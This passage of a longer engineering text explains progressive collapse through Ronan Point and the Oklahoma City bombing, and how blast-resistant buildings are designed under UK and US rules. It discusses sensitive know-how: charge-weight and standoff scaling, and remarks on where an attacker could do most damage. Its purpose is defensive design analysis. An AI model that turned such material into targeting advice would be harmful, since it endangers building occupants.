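Designers of panel buildings worked from a code of practice called CP114. Engineer-it's *Structural design failures* points out that the code was written mainly for frames of beams and columns cast on site. Concrete poured in place runs continuously through the joints, so a frame can carry some load around a gap even if nobody designed it to. A stack of separate panels can do this only if the designer builds that ability into the joints, and CP114 did not deal properly with how to connect panels. An engineer could check that each panel was strong enough for its share of the weight and wind, find an adequate margin everywhere, and never consider what would happen if a panel were lost.

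The inquiry found a "blind spot" among those who worked on such buildings, and a general belief that any building that met the regulations was safe. Hansard records that a European concrete committee had already warned in 1967 of progressive collapse in panel buildings. In *The LPS files*, Apps and Brack describe a draft London County Council report from 1962 on the Danish system used at Ronan Point. The draft called the system satisfactory up to 11 storeys and added that the by-laws would presumably require greater rigidity above that height, but an editor crossed out the sentence about the by-laws.

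The housing minister told Parliament in November 1968 that the inquiry had attributed the extent of the collapse to the design, not to poor workmanship (Hansard). But consultants who drilled into the joints of one flank wall in 1984 found sound mortar across only about half the width on average, and Pearson and Delatte report that investigators found appalling workmanship when the block was dismantled. Better mortar might have made the wall harder to dislodge, but once the wall had gone, the floor above had no other support, however good the workmanship.

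### Strong members and a structure that survives losing one

The chance of a collapse like this one is a product of three probabilities:

P(collapse) = P(explosion) × P(wall lost | explosion) × P(collapse | wall lost)

where the vertical bar means "given". Cutting off the gas makes an explosion less likely. A larger margin in the wall makes it less likely that an explosion removes it. An alternate load path, which is a second route by which the structure can carry its weight, makes it less likely that losing the wall brings down anything else.

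A stronger wall helps only against loads up to its new strength. Doubling the resistance of the joint to 24 kPa would have been enough for most domestic gas explosions but not for one of 84 kPa. An alternate load path helps whatever removes the wall, including causes the designer never thought of. This is important because, as Somes observes, only a small minority of building failures come from the kinds of load that designers explicitly consider. It is even more important against an attacker, who can apply a load large enough to make the loss of the wall almost certain. The alternate path still helps in that case, unless the attack also destroys the members that provide it.

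The places with the largest margins against ordinary loads can be those where damage is most likely to spread. The Building Research Establishment found the smallest margins at the ends of the flank walls on the lowest storeys, which carry the most weight, but judged that damage at a bottom corner was probably the least likely to spread. The most dangerous place was high up near a corner, where few other members could take over the load but enough of the building remained above to start a collapse. The walls there carried little weight, so an ordinary check would have shown a comfortable factor of safety.

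A gas leak could have happened in any of the 110 flats, whereas an attacker who understood the drawings could have chosen a corner flat on a high floor.

The inquiry used fire brigade records to estimate that gas explosions damaged the structure of about 3.5 in every million homes with gas each year. For 110 flats over 60 years, that gives a 2.3% chance of at least one such explosion in the block. In *Progressive collapse*, a letter from 1982, Verulam called the figure about 40 times too high and expected one unstrengthened block in 2,000 to suffer a similar collapse in 60 years. The two estimates measure different things, since most structural damage does not bring down a corner of the building. A low figure for collapse fits the record, because in 1985 the Building Research Establishment knew of no other progressive collapse of an occupied high-rise panel block anywhere. But even 1 in 2,000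 is about seven times the lifetime failure probability that the Eurocodes now allow for a single member.

### Three remedies

The government told councils in November 1968 to check their tall panel blocks for progressive collapse, and in 1970 it extended the requirement to all new buildings of five or more storeys. *Review of international research on structural robustness and disproportionate collapse* (2011), a report by the engineering firm Arup for the British government, traces what followed. By 1985 the official guidance, Approved Document A, contained three methods.

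Ties are continuous lines of steel that hold a building together across each floor and up through its columns and walls. If a support fails, the floor above can sag and hang from its ties, which act as cables, or the walls above can act together as a deep beam. In 1971 the Institution of Structural Engineers proposed the original tie force for framed buildings, 25 kilonewtons per metre of floor width for spans of up to 5 metres.

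That is less than it sounds. Suppose a floor loses a support and has to span 10 metres instead of 5, with a total load of 7.2 kPa, the heaviest load the basic figure covered. A cable under tension T that carries a load w over a span L sags by wL²/8T. With T at 25 kilonewtons per metre, the floor would have to sag 3.6 metres, more than the height of a normal room. At twice the tension, it would still sag 1.8 metres. The actual load is usually lighter and the frame helps, but ties alone may not catch the floor. Arup concludes that tying undoubtedly makes buildings more robust, but that nobody has quantified by how much.

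To check for alternate load paths, the designer removes each column or length of load-bearing wall from the calculation, one at a time, and works out what would fall. The 1970 rules allowed damage only in the storey concerned and those directly above and below. Within each storey, no more than 70 square metres or 15% of the floor could fall, whichever was smaller. The check tests for the alternate load paths that Ronan Point lacked, but it assumes that the neighbouring walls and columns stay intact. The Building Research Establishment points out that any real event violent enough to remove a wall will also damage its neighbours.

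Some members support so much that the building could not survive losing them. The designer must design each of these as a key element, which can withstand 34 kPa from any direction on itself and on any cladding attached to it, together with a third of the usual wind and occupancy loads. Safety then depends again on the margin in a single member, but that member is designed for a heavier load.

### Where 34 kPa came from

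The figure is 5 pounds per square inch converted to metric units. According to the Building Research Establishment, the authorities chose it as a practical target without firm data. The trial judge's estimate of the pressure in the Ronan Point explosion was two and a half times higher, although people often take the figure for that pressure.

The standard for existing blocks without gas was even less connected to any expected load. The government set it at half the pressure, 17 kPa, because a typical ceiling slab at Ronan Point would fail at about that pressure from below, and a higher standard would have meant redesigning the floors. The authorities based the design load on the strength the buildings could reach, and relied on removing the gas to keep the actual load down.

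| | Pressure (kPa) |
|---|---|
| Flank wall joint fails in the inquiry's test | 12 |
| Standard for existing blocks without gas | 17 |
| Level that gas explosions in buildings rarely exceed | 20 |
| Key element | 34 |
| Trial judge's estimate for Ronan Point | 84 |
| Ideal mixture of gas and air in a sealed space | 700 |

So 34 kPa exceeds the pressure of most domestic gas explosions by a reasonable margin, but is far below the worst case. In 1984, consultants for Newham Council proposed doubling it to 68 kPa for Ronan Point. The Building Research Establishment saw no case for this if the council kept bottled gas for heating out of the building, and thought it hopelessly impractical to design homes for the theoretical maximum pressure.

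Above 34 kPa, the outcome depends on the design method. If an explosion destroys an ordinary column in a building with good alternate load paths, the damage should stay within the permitted area, but if it destroys a key element, more than that area will fall, because designers designate an element as key when its loss would have that effect. Arup describes this as a "cliff edge". If the judge's 84 kPa was right, a flank wall designed as a key element would probably still have failed at Ronan Point and brought down the corner. A bomb can easily exceed 34 kPa. Somes gives a peak of about 1,100 kPa one metre from a kilogram of TNT, though it lasts less than a millisecond.

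### The present rule

The regulation for England still requires that accidental damage to a building not be disproportionate to its cause. For flats of five to fifteen storeys, the guidance recommends either both horizontal and vertical ties or a check that the building can lose any one support. Amendments in 2013 raised the area that may fall from 70 to 100 square metres, still subject to the 15% limit. If losing a support would bring down more than this, that support must be designed as a key element. For buildings above fifteen storeys, as Ronan Point was, the designer must carry out a systematic risk assessment covering both normal and abnormal hazards.

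A designer of a ten-storey block can therefore comply by providing ties, without checking whether the building would survive losing a column. Arup found that this was common and that designers seldom analysed alternate load paths. Column spacing has also grown since the rules took shape. In a typical older frame, with columns spaced at 6 by 6 metres, losing a column at the edge leaves two bays unsupported, or 72 square metres. With columns at 12 by 13.5 metres, which Arup says is now common, the same loss leaves 324 square metres unsupported.

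The regulation covers only accidents. Arup notes that health and safety law requires designers to consider foreseeable attacks, but the building regulations do not address them. A design that follows the regulations may well limit the damage from a bomb, but only because a lost column leaves the same gap whether an accident or a bomb destroyed it.

### What later surveys found

Strengthening the existing blocks depended on knowing which ones needed it. In 1985 the Building Research Establishment counted 46 other blocks over six storeys with joints like those at Ronan Point, all strengthened to 17 kPa. It also counted 43 later blocks with a different joint designed for 34 kPa. A structural report for Southwark Council notes that the 1985 list placed the Ledbury Estate in south London in the later group. According to the London Museum's *Built to fail*, engineers who checked the estate after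 the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017 found that its towers had never been strengthened and still had gas, and the residents voted for demolition.

Apps and Brack count 740 high-rise panel blocks still standing in England and 192 in Scotland, built using several systems. About 350 of the English blocks and 59 of the Scottish ones still have mains gas. Some of these may meet the 34 kPa standard, so the figures don't show how many are dangerous. The Building Safety Regulator is now reviewing the blocks, nearly sixty years after the inquiry recommended that councils do so.

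## The Oklahoma City bombing, 1995: how losing a few columns brought down nearly half a building

On 19 April 1995, at about nine in the morning, a truck bomb exploded in front of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. It killed 168 people and brought down nearly half of the building. As at Ronan Point, the collapse did far more damage than the explosion. But this explosion was deliberate and much more powerful, and the building had a concrete frame cast on site instead of stacked panels.

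The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent a team of engineers to investigate in May. Sozen, Thornton and colleagues recount this in *The Oklahoma City Bombing* (1998), one of three papers that team members published under that title. Engineers still disagree about parts of their account, including how much of the collapse to blame on one large girder.

### Four columns at street level

The Murrah Building was a nine-storey office block built between 1974 and 1976. Its weight rested on an ordinary moment frame, a grid of beams and columns with stiff joints but without the extra reinforcement that codes require in earthquake zones. The building was 67 metres long and 30.5 metres deep, with columns every 6.1 metres along its length (Hayes, Woodson and colleagues, *Earthquake Resistance and Blast Resistance*, 2004). Concrete walls around the lifts and stairs resisted the wind.

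On the street side, nine columns stood between the corners of the building, but only four of them, 12.2 metres apart, continued to the ground. The other five ended at the third floor, two storeys above the street, on a transfer girder, a beam that passes the load of the columns above it to other columns below. The girder was 1.5 metres deep and 0.9 metres wide. Because of it, each of the four ground-floor columns carried about twice the load of a column higher up.

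The investigators found that the building's design followed the codes of its day and that the detailing was very good, according to *Oklahoma City Bombing 1995*, a summary by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Corley and Sturm (2001), in *Forensic Engineering*, report that nothing in the original documents, the code or the team's interviews suggested that the designers had to consider a blast or an earthquake. Both were outside the design basis, the set of loads and events that a design has to withstand.

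### From three columns to nearly half the building

Mlakar, Corley and colleagues (1998) estimated from the size of the crater that the bomb released as much energy as about 4,000 pounds (1,800 kg) of TNT. They concluded that it destroyed one ground-floor column directly and that the pressure wave broke the columns on either side. The nearest column shattered. *Murrah Federal Building*, a Penn State student case study, explains that the other two failed in shear. The sudden sideways push was more than each column could pass on to its supports at top and bottom, so it snapped there before it had time to bend.

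The transfer girder had rested on a column every 12.2 metres. With three adjacent columns gone, the nearest remaining supports were about 49 metres apart. If the load per metre stays the same, the bending moment in a beam grows with the square of the span, so four times the span means sixteen times the moment, which is more than any ordinary factor of safety covers. Hayes and colleagues conclude that even an undamaged girder could not have carried the load across the gap, either by bending or by hanging like a cable.

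Losing only the middle column would have doubled the span and quadrupled the bending moment. NIST reports that the investigators thought this frame could not have withstood that either, because the added load would have overloaded the columns on either side.

The blast also destroyed parts of several floors directly. A floor slab normally sags in the middle, which stretches its underside. Concrete is weak in tension, so designers put steel near the bottom of the slab at mid-span. The Murrah Building's slabs had no steel near the top there. The glass front gave way at once, and the pressure wave entered and pushed harder on the slabs from below than from above. They bent upwards, which stretched the face that had no steel. Their margin against the weight of people and furniture did little to resist this upward load. Hayes and colleagues put the area that the blast destroyed directly at 223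 square metres on the second floor, 195 on the third, 98 on the fourth and 28 on the fifth.

Lew's NIST slides, *Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building*, report that the blast itself destroyed 4% of the building's total floor area, and that blast and collapse together destroyed 42%. The collapse therefore increased the area lost about tenfold, and most of the dead were crushed. Corley, Mlakar and colleagues (1998), summarizing the team's findings, consider the damage consistent with what one would expect from so large a bomb exploding beside an ordinary 1970s frame.

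### A rival account from the rescue

The official team reached the site about three weeks after the bombing and did not see what rescuers had found as they removed the debris. The engineers who worked with the rescuers formed a different view. In *Murrah Building Bombing Revisited*, Osteraas (2006) draws on first-hand observation of the debris and thousands of photographs from the rescue. He agrees that the loss of a few columns, four by his count, caused the collapse. But he thinks the blast itself may have destroyed only one, and that the other three buckled after it removed the floors and beams that braced them.

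Floors hold a column in place sideways at each storey. The load at which a slender column buckles is

P = π²EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section, and L is the length between braced points. Removing the bracing at one floor doubles L and cuts the buckling load to a quarter, although nothing has touched the column. A thick concrete column loses less than this, because it would normally crush before it buckled.

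Some of the physical evidence fits this explanation. Penn State reports that parts of the nearest column survived, and that the girder lay in the debris rotated 90 degrees, as if the sagging floors had pulled it inwards. Osteraas offers the idea only as a possibility. If he is right, stronger columns alone would have helped less than the official account implies, and floors that could resist an upward push would have helped more.

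### The dispute over the girder

Many later writers say the collapse spread through the transfer girder. *Progressive Collapse Basics*, published by the American Institute of Steel Construction, describes how the bomb destroyed or badly damaged three columns and the girder failed without their support. Hardly anyone disputes that the building failed this way, but there is disagreement about whether a building without the girder would have fared much better.

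Byfield and Paramasivam (2011), in *Murrah Building Collapse*, tested this with a model. They developed a method for predicting which columns a blast will break. For the real building, it predicted that one column would shatter and two would fail in shear, as the official team had concluded. They then replaced the girder with ordinary beams and columns and applied the same blast, and the extent of the collapse was largely unchanged. Byfield, Kasim and colleagues' later *A Review of Progressive Collapse Research and Regulations* reports that a section 42 metres wide would still have fallen, compared with 48 metres in the actual event, even with every column on the face continuing to the ground and continuous reinforcement through the joints.

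The extra columns made so little difference because the same blast would have hit them too. The three lost columns in the real building left a gap of four 12.2-metre bays. A 42-metre gap is about seven 6.1-metre bays, which by the same reckoning means six lost columns instead of three.

This result depends on the model's predictions for columns the building never had, and the model has been checked here against only one bombing. In that check, it matched the official team's reconstruction, which Osteraas disputes. If two of the three columns in fact buckled, the model produced the right pattern by the wrong mechanism, and its predictions for the extra columns are less reliable. The result still seriously challenges the usual explanation, because few of those who blame the girder have calculated what would have happened without it.

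Byfield and Paramasivam blame the collapse on the combination of a glass front, an open-plan interior and the lack of any alternate load path that could cope with the loss of several columns. In the Second World War, by contrast, British investigators found that progressive collapse was extremely rare in framed buildings, even when bombs had removed the support of several outer columns. The brick walls between the columns of those buildings acted as diagonal props.

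### Earthquake detailing

According to NIST, the official team estimated that the kind of reinforcement used in earthquake zones would have reduced the collapsed area by 50% to 80%. FEMA's *Mitigation Assessment Team Report* describes a frame reinforced this way, called a special moment frame. Closed steel hoops wrap the columns and keep cracked concrete in place, the main bars run continuously, and the joints can transfer large forces. The frame can bend a long way before it breaks, so it can pass load to neighbouring members as it deforms.

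Hayes and colleagues later made a more detailed estimate. Two of them, Corley and Sozen, had also served on the official team, so this was not an independent check. They supposed the Murrah Building stood in San Francisco, designed ways to strengthen it against earthquakes there without considering bombs, and then applied the 1995 blast to each design. Lew gives the estimated costs.

| Strengthening along the building's length | Estimated cost | Floor area lost |
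|---|---|---|
| None (as built) | – | 42% |
| Wide piers and deep beams on the street face | $2.37 million | 4% |
| Special moment frame on the street face | $3.64 million | 4% |
| Two walls inside the building | $1.95 million | 34% |
| The same two walls, nearer the street | $2.30 million | 31% |

To get these figures, they removed every member that the blast would destroy and checked whether the rest could carry twice the building's weight. They doubled the weight because the loss would be sudden. A weight W placed suddenly on a spring of stiffness k does work Wx as it drops a distance x, while the spring stores ½kx². The two are equal at x = 2W/k, twice the distance the spring would settle if the same weight were applied slowly. A damaged frame therefore needed a static capacity of at least twice the load to be clearly safe.

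The special moment frame had a capacity of 2.3 times the load, about 15% more than it needed. The piers and deep beams reached only 1.9 times the load in a two-dimensional calculation, and 2.3 once the team included the beams running back into the building. These are thin margins for a calculation that involves so much judgement. The 4% is also partly an assumption, because the team assumed that the blast would destroy the same areas of floor as in 1995 and calculated only that nothing further would fall.

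All of these designs met the same earthquake standard, yet the estimated loss ranged from 4% to 34%. An earthquake shakes the whole building, so a strong wall can help almost anywhere inside. A bomb in the street puts most of its load on the street face, and the interior walls did not strengthen that face. Hayes and colleagues warn against applying their results to buildings strengthened for milder earthquakes or to steel frames. FEMA later sponsored an analysis of the same bomb in front of a typical steel building (Modern Steel Construction, 2011).

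These results seem to contradict Byfield and Paramasivam, whose model also had a column every 6.1 metres and continuous reinforcement but still lost 42 metres of the building. The size of the columns probably explains much of the difference. The special moment frame added new columns measuring 0.61 by 1.22 metres in front of the old ones, and Hayes and colleagues estimated that the blast would shatter only two of them at ground level. Continuous reinforcement can bridge a gap that size, but is much less useful when six columns are gone. The two groups also used different methods to predict blast damage, which may explain some of the disagreement.

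### Whether the bomber chose a weak point

The engineering investigations do not establish that the bomber aimed at the building's weakest point. According to FEMA, the official team set out to review the damage, determine how the building failed and look for ways to reduce such damage in future. It did not investigate why the bomber chose the building or the spot.

The collapse is weak evidence of whether the bomber knew where the frame was weak. If Byfield and Paramasivam are right, a bomb of this size in that street would have brought down much the same width of building with or without the girder, so someone who knew nothing about the frame could have caused the same collapse. As in the earlier example of a blow against many points, a heavier load may have substituted for knowledge of the weak ones. The bomber certainly chose the size of the load, which was far beyond anything in the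 design basis.

### Rules that take away a column

American rules now deal with the spread of damage directly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which is responsible for federal buildings, published guidelines on progressive collapse in 2000, according to IRMI's *Quantifying the Risk for Progressive Collapse in New and Existing Buildings*. The current version is GSA's *Alternate Path Analysis & Design Guidelines for Progressive Collapse Resistance* (2013), revised in 2016. Its method of analysis comes from the Department of Defense's *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009), also known as UFC 4-023-03. The American Society of Civil Engineers has since published its own standard, ASCE/SEI 76.

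According to the military document, its method ignores the cause of the damage because there have been too few progressive collapses to estimate the probability of any particular hazard. The required protection depends only on the consequences, mainly the number of people in the building, so the method avoids the dispute over attack probabilities.

As in the British check, the designer removes one column at a time from the calculation, but needs to check only certain places. For outer columns, the minimum is one near the middle of a long side, one near the middle of a short side and one at a corner, plus any place where the layout changes sharply. The designer repeats the check at the first storey, at mid-height, just below the roof and above any change in column size. The designer assumes that the beams above the missing column are still continuous.

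For buildings in the higher risk categories, the Department of Defense also requires stronger outer columns on the first storey. Each column's shear strength must exceed the shear it would experience when bent to its limit, so that it bends before it snaps. This addresses how two of the Murrah Building's columns failed, according to the official account. The requirements apply to all new military buildings of three or more storeys. Since June 2024, strengthening existing buildings has been optional.

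The two agencies differ on whether hardening can replace an alternate load path. GSA allows this for some buildings, with approval, if the designer makes the columns strong enough to survive a defined threat. The Department of Defense requires the column-removal check even for a building designed to resist a specific bomb. Its rule is safer if the bomb is larger than expected.

### When several columns go at once

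Checking a design by removing one column at a time makes sense for accidents. If each column had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing three particular neighbours would be one in a billion. But a large bomb hits neighbouring columns together, so if one fails, the next is much more likely to fail too.

The military rules make a small allowance for this. If another column stands close to the one being removed, within 30% of the length of the bay's longest side, the designer must remove both. The Murrah Building's street-level bays measured 12.2 by 10.7 metres, so the rule would have covered columns within about 3.7 metres of each other. The front columns stood 12.2 metres apart, so an engineer applying today's rule would still have removed them one at a time.

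The original building would probably have failed even that check. But Byfield and colleagues argue that a version able to survive the loss of one column would still have collapsed, because the bomb removed three. Paramasivam (2008), in *Protective Design Against Disproportionate Collapse of RC and Steel Framed Buildings*, similarly concludes that complying with the GSA guidelines would not have saved the building. Both conclusions rest on the same modelling as the case against the girder.

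The rule is also easier to satisfy when columns are closer together, although closer columns do not narrow the area of blast damage. A building with columns every 6.1 metres passes if it can bridge 12.2 metres, while one with columns every 12.2 metres has to bridge 24.4. In Byfield and Paramasivam's version of the Murrah Building, satisfying the rule would have shown that the frame could bridge 12.2 metres, but the bomb would have opened a gap of about 42 metres.

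Designing the columns as key elements for 34 kPa, the British alternative, would not have saved them either. Byfield and colleagues put the peak pressure on them at around 10,000 kPa, about 300 times the design value, although it lasted only a few thousandths of a second.

Some buildings can survive the loss of more than one column. Before the demolition of the Hotel San Diego, researchers removed two neighbouring outer columns at once, including one at a corner, and the frame and its brick infill bridged the gap. In another test, at the eleven-storey Crowne Plaza hotel in Texas, researchers removed four columns, and the structure above moved by only 50 millimetres. The Texas building was empty of furniture and people, so its frame carried less than it would in use. The researchers chose how many columns to remove in both tests, whereas a designer preparing for an attack has to estimate that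 number from the size of the bomb and its distance from the building.

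## Designing for an assumed bomb: charge weight, distance and the new Oklahoma City federal building

Engineers can estimate snow loads by fitting a curve to weather records, but they cannot do this for truck bombs, because there have been too few of them and the next bomber can choose a larger one. They instead assume a charge weight, which is the amount of explosive, and a standoff distance, which is the distance between the building and the nearest place a bomb could be. They can calculate the load on the building fairly well from these two numbers, but predicting whether an attacker will use a larger charge or get closer is much harder.

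### From a charge weight to a load

When a bomb explodes, the air pressure on a nearby wall jumps almost instantly to a peak and then dies away, usually within a few hundredths of a second. The impulse is the area under the curve of pressure against time. Parts of a building that respond quickly fail if the peak pressure is too high. Heavy walls and columns have barely begun to move by the time the blast has passed, so whether they fail depends more on the impulse.

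Structure magazine's *Revisions to ASCE/SEI 59* describes the basic procedure in the American standard for blast protection. The engineer converts the explosive to an equivalent weight of TNT and finds the peak pressure and impulse for that weight at the given distance. Both are higher on a wall facing the explosion, because the wave pushes harder when it bounces off a surface than when it passes by. The engineer then replaces the real pressure curve with a triangle that has the same peak and area, where the area is the impulse. For example, a peak of 100 kPa and an impulse of 500 kPa-milliseconds give a triangle lasting 10 milliseconds. Finally, the engineer calculates how far each wall, column and window bends under that pulse.

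One set of curves can serve for charges of every size because of a scaling law that Bertram Hopkinson and Carl Cranz found independently about a century ago. They defined the scaled distance as

Z = R / W^(1/3)

where R is the distance and W the weight of the charge. Two explosions at the same scaled distance produce the same peak pressure. If the charge is eight times as heavy and the distance twice as long, the scaled distance is 2R / (8W)^(1/3) = 2R / (2 × W^(1/3)), which is the original Z. So doubling the distance offsets an eightfold charge. Since the cube root of 2 is 1.26, only 26% more distance offsets a doubling of the charge.

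However, this is true only of the peak pressure. The blast's duration also grows with the cube root of the charge, so eight times the charge at twice the distance produces a pulse that lasts twice as long and has twice the impulse. At moderate distances, the impulse from a given charge is roughly inversely proportional to distance, which makes it roughly proportional to W^(2/3) / R. As the charge grows, the distance must therefore increase more to keep the impulse constant than to keep the peak pressure constant.

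| Charge multiplied by | Distance multiplied by, for the same peak pressure | Distance multiplied by, for the same impulse (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |

For the heavy walls and columns that hold a building up, the table's right-hand column is often the better guide. Distance still helps protect them, but less than the cube root suggests.

### Why distance is cheap, and what it depends on

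American guidance has long treated distance as the best protection. According to FEMA, the primary strategy against bombs, and usually the easiest, is to keep explosives as far away as possible. The Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018) calls this the most cost-effective strategy. Where planners have identified a bomb threat, the same document advises against putting any new building closer than 1.19 × W^(1/3) metres, where W is the charge weight in kilograms, however strong the building's walls. For a charge like the one in Oklahoma City in 1995, equivalent to about 1,800 kg of TNT, that distance is 14.5 metres.

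The main cost of distance is land. A building 60 metres square with a standoff of 15 metres on every side needs a plot of 8,100 square metres. Doubling the standoff to 30 metres increases the plot to 14,400 square metres. The extra land may cost almost nothing on a military base, but in a city centre another owner's building may already occupy it. As the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1013/14* points out, planners can trade the cost of land against the cost of hardening, which rises as the standoff shrinks.

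Standoff also depends on what stops a vehicle from coming closer. The Pentagon's 2018 standard distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The first parks a vehicle bomb and leaves. Planners assume that this attacker will not drive anywhere that would attract notice, so kerbs, landscaping or even painted lines may be enough to maintain the distance. The second is willing to die and drives straight at the building, so the barrier must be able to stop the vehicle. The energy it must absorb grows with the square of the speed, so a bend in the road that halves a truck's speed cuts the energy to a quarter.

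A building's standoff distance can depend on whether planners assume a parked or a moving vehicle bomb. At a guarded entrance, they measure the distance for a parked bomb from the point where guards check identification, and for a moving one from the last barrier that can stop a vehicle. Planners may ignore drop-off lanes and measure to the nearest legal parking space, provided nobody leaves a vehicle unattended in the lane. Maintaining that standoff requires someone to enforce the rule.

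Guards can also reduce the design charge. If they search vehicles at an outer perimeter, the designer may assume a smaller bomb inside it than outside. This is an advantage over designing for snow, where nobody can limit the load. But the margin then depends on how well the guards search, as well as on the strength of the concrete.

### The building that replaced the Murrah Building

Within three months of the bombing, Congress appropriated $40 million for a new federal building in Oklahoma City. GSA adopted guidelines for blast resistance in January 1997, and employees moved into the building in December 2003, according to GSA's *Oklahoma City Federal Building* (2004). Robert Smilowitz, the project's blast consultant, summarized the guidelines for Building Design+Construction's *Federal Building is Secure and Sustainable*. They call for as much standoff as the site allows, a structure that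 survives the loss of a column or a section of wall, as little flying debris as possible, and interior partitions that shield the people inside.

GSA had planned to use three city blocks near the old site, but settled for two because it could not buy the third at a price it thought reasonable. The building is on the southern block and a park is on the northern one. The outer walls are at least 50 feet (15 metres) from the surrounding streets, and the car park is more than 100 feet (30 metres) away. There is no parking under the building. Bollards, concrete walls and the slope of the ground keep vehicles from getting closer. By the scaling law, a charge 30 metres away has to be eight times as heavy as one at 15 metres to produce the same peak pressure.

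The Murrah Building had nine storeys. The new building has three in its east wing and four in its west wing, and is between 16 and 20 metres high, so far less would fall if a support failed. According to KGOU's *Technological And Engineering Lessons From The Oklahoma City Bombing* (2015), the architect, Carol Ross Barney, said that a much shorter building would confine any future collapse to a small area. But Edward Feiner, GSA's chief architect, told Building Design+Construction that the height had more to do with matching the neighbouring buildings than with security.

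The outer walls are foot-thick reinforced concrete, cast on site, and carry the building's weight along their whole length. CRSI's *U.S. (Murrah) Federal Office Building*, from the trade body for reinforcing steel, presents this as a strength because the building does not depend on a few columns along its edge. Some parts also contain extra steel. GSA reports that the building could lose any one major support without the rest failing. But Feiner said GSA would be less inclined to use such walls again, because the designers had to consider progressive collapse along the entire façade, not just at the columns.

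Each window has an outer pane of heat-strengthened glass, an air gap, and an inner pane of laminated glass, which cracks but holds together. Steel angles and structural silicone fix the inner pane to a steel frame that can bend without flying out. Smilowitz's team chose the glass to keep the hazard to occupants low under the pressure pulse in GSA's criteria, and accepted that it might break. In a test for a federal building in Las Vegas, a blast had turned the metal sunscreens on a sample wall into projectiles, a danger that a calculation of the wall's strength would not have revealed. So the designers in Oklahoma City used nylon mesh and reinforced plastic instead of metal.

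Building Design+Construction puts the construction cost at $34.3 million, or about $190 per square foot, which Feiner called "right in the ball park" for a federal building of that size. Other published figures range from $33 million, in Tradeline's *New Oklahoma City Federal Building Dedicated* (2004), to $35 million, in Ross Barney Architects' *Oklahoma City Federal Building*. None of these totals shows how much was spent on blast protection. Feiner's comment suggests the share was modest, although a low building on a large plot is relatively easy to protect.

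### Levels of protection and who chooses the charge

The Pentagon's standard describes four levels of protection by the damage that each allows.

| Level | Damage to the building | People in the damaged area |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Heavy, but progressive collapse is unlikely | Most have serious injuries and some may die |
| Low | Too costly to repair, but no progressive collapse | Most have minor to moderate injuries; deaths are unlikely |
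| Medium | Worth repairing | Minor to moderate injuries are possible; deaths are unlikely |
| High | Minimal, and the building is usable at once | Superficial injuries only |

ASCE/SEI 59 also has four levels of protection. A level means little unless the charge weight and distance are given, because a building with high protection against a suitcase bomb may have none against a truck bomb. A factor of safety likewise means little without the expected load.

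For civilian federal buildings, the decision follows a process set by the Interagency Security Committee, which President Clinton created six months after the bombing. Under the committee's *The Risk Management Process* (2024), a building receives one to four points each for the importance of its work, its symbolism, its population, its size and the threat to its tenants. The total gives a security level from I to IV, which officials can raise or lower by one for other reasons. Agencies may assign level V to exceptional sites. The committee uses the Oklahoma City Federal Building as an example of medium symbolism, worth three points. The building would get three more for its 181,000 square feet and another three for population, based on the 350 or so employees it had in 2004. The remaining two scores depend on which agencies are in the building.

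Each security level has a baseline of protection, which applies only until security specialists have assessed the risks to the particular building. The specialists use a design-basis threat report, which profiles the attackers that federal buildings might face and what they can do. The report is restricted, so any charge weight in it is not public. The specialists recommend measures, but the tenants decide whether to adopt them, through a committee if several agencies share the building. If the site or the budget rules out the recommended protection, the tenants can accept the remaining risk, as long as they record their reasons.

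On military bases, planners, antiterrorism officers and a local working group choose the design-basis threat for each building, based on how likely the threats are and how valuable the building's contents are. If they do not also set a level of protection, only the Department of Defense's minimum standards apply, and these no longer assume a particular bomb. An earlier edition, *UFC 4-010-01* (2003), made keeping terrorists as far away as possible the primary design strategy. It based its minimum distances on explosive weights listed in a separate document. The department said it restricted that document because an attacker who knew the weights could exploit them.

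The 2018 revision cancelled that document. New buildings must now be 50 feet from the edge of the base, or 20 feet if there is at least 30 feet of clear ground outside. The list of design strategies now begins with preventing collapse, which applies at any distance. The department reasons that nobody can predict where or how terrorists will strike, and that protecting every building against the worst case would cost too much. It has in effect moved its minimum standard from an assumed bomb towards robustness, and keeps the assumed bomb for buildings with an identified threat.

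The Department of Homeland Security's *Reference Manual to Mitigate Potential Terrorist Attacks Against Buildings* (2011) lets private owners decide which threats to protect against, and notes that the United States has no unified security standard for private buildings. ASCE/SEI 59 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator adopts it. Its latest edition came out in late 2022, and Donald Dusenberry, who chaired the committee behind it, described it to ASCE (2023) as "a modest update".

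### A larger bomb, or a closer one

The design margin is fairly reliable against a bomb no larger and no closer than the designer assumed, because a wall that can resist the blast will do so whatever the attacker knows or wants. Some features also help against larger bombs. For instance, ASCE/SEI 59 requires a window's fixings to be at least 1.5 times as strong as its frame, so the frame should bend before the whole window tears loose. This order of failure doesn't depend on an exact charge weight. Alternate load paths help in a similar way.

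But an attacker can bring a larger bomb than the designers assumed, and the walls and windows may not be strong enough to resist it. Under cube-root scaling, each 26% increase in distance doubles the charge an attacker needs for the same peak pressure. A larger charge takes more material, a bigger vehicle and more preparation, which gives the police more chances to notice. The Interagency Security Committee suggests that the planning needed for a large attack could deter some attackers. How much protection the extra distance gives depends on how hard it is to obtain more explosive, which engineers cannot calculate.

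Halving the distance to the bomb raises the peak pressure as much as multiplying the charge by eight. An open gate that lets a vehicle get closer to the building can therefore do more harm than a moderate error in the assumed charge, and checking the barriers may protect the building more than adding a few centimetres of concrete.

ASCE/SEI 59 covers single explosions, so an attack with several in sequence falls outside the calculation. Structure magazine's article on the standard states that some risk always remains, because owners and designers do not control the events that threaten a building, especially when someone intends harm.

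### Attacks that move elsewhere

An attacker who cannot overcome a building's defences may choose another target. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler looked for such shifts in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 (*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, 1993). They estimated how the numbers of different kinds of attack moved together over time, then tested whether each kind rose or fell after a new policy began. A study of hijackings alone would have missed any increase in other attacks.

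There is evidence that two kinds of protection shifted attacks to other targets or methods. After airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations increased. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell, but assassinations increased. People who were protected inside the embassies were still vulnerable when they went outside.

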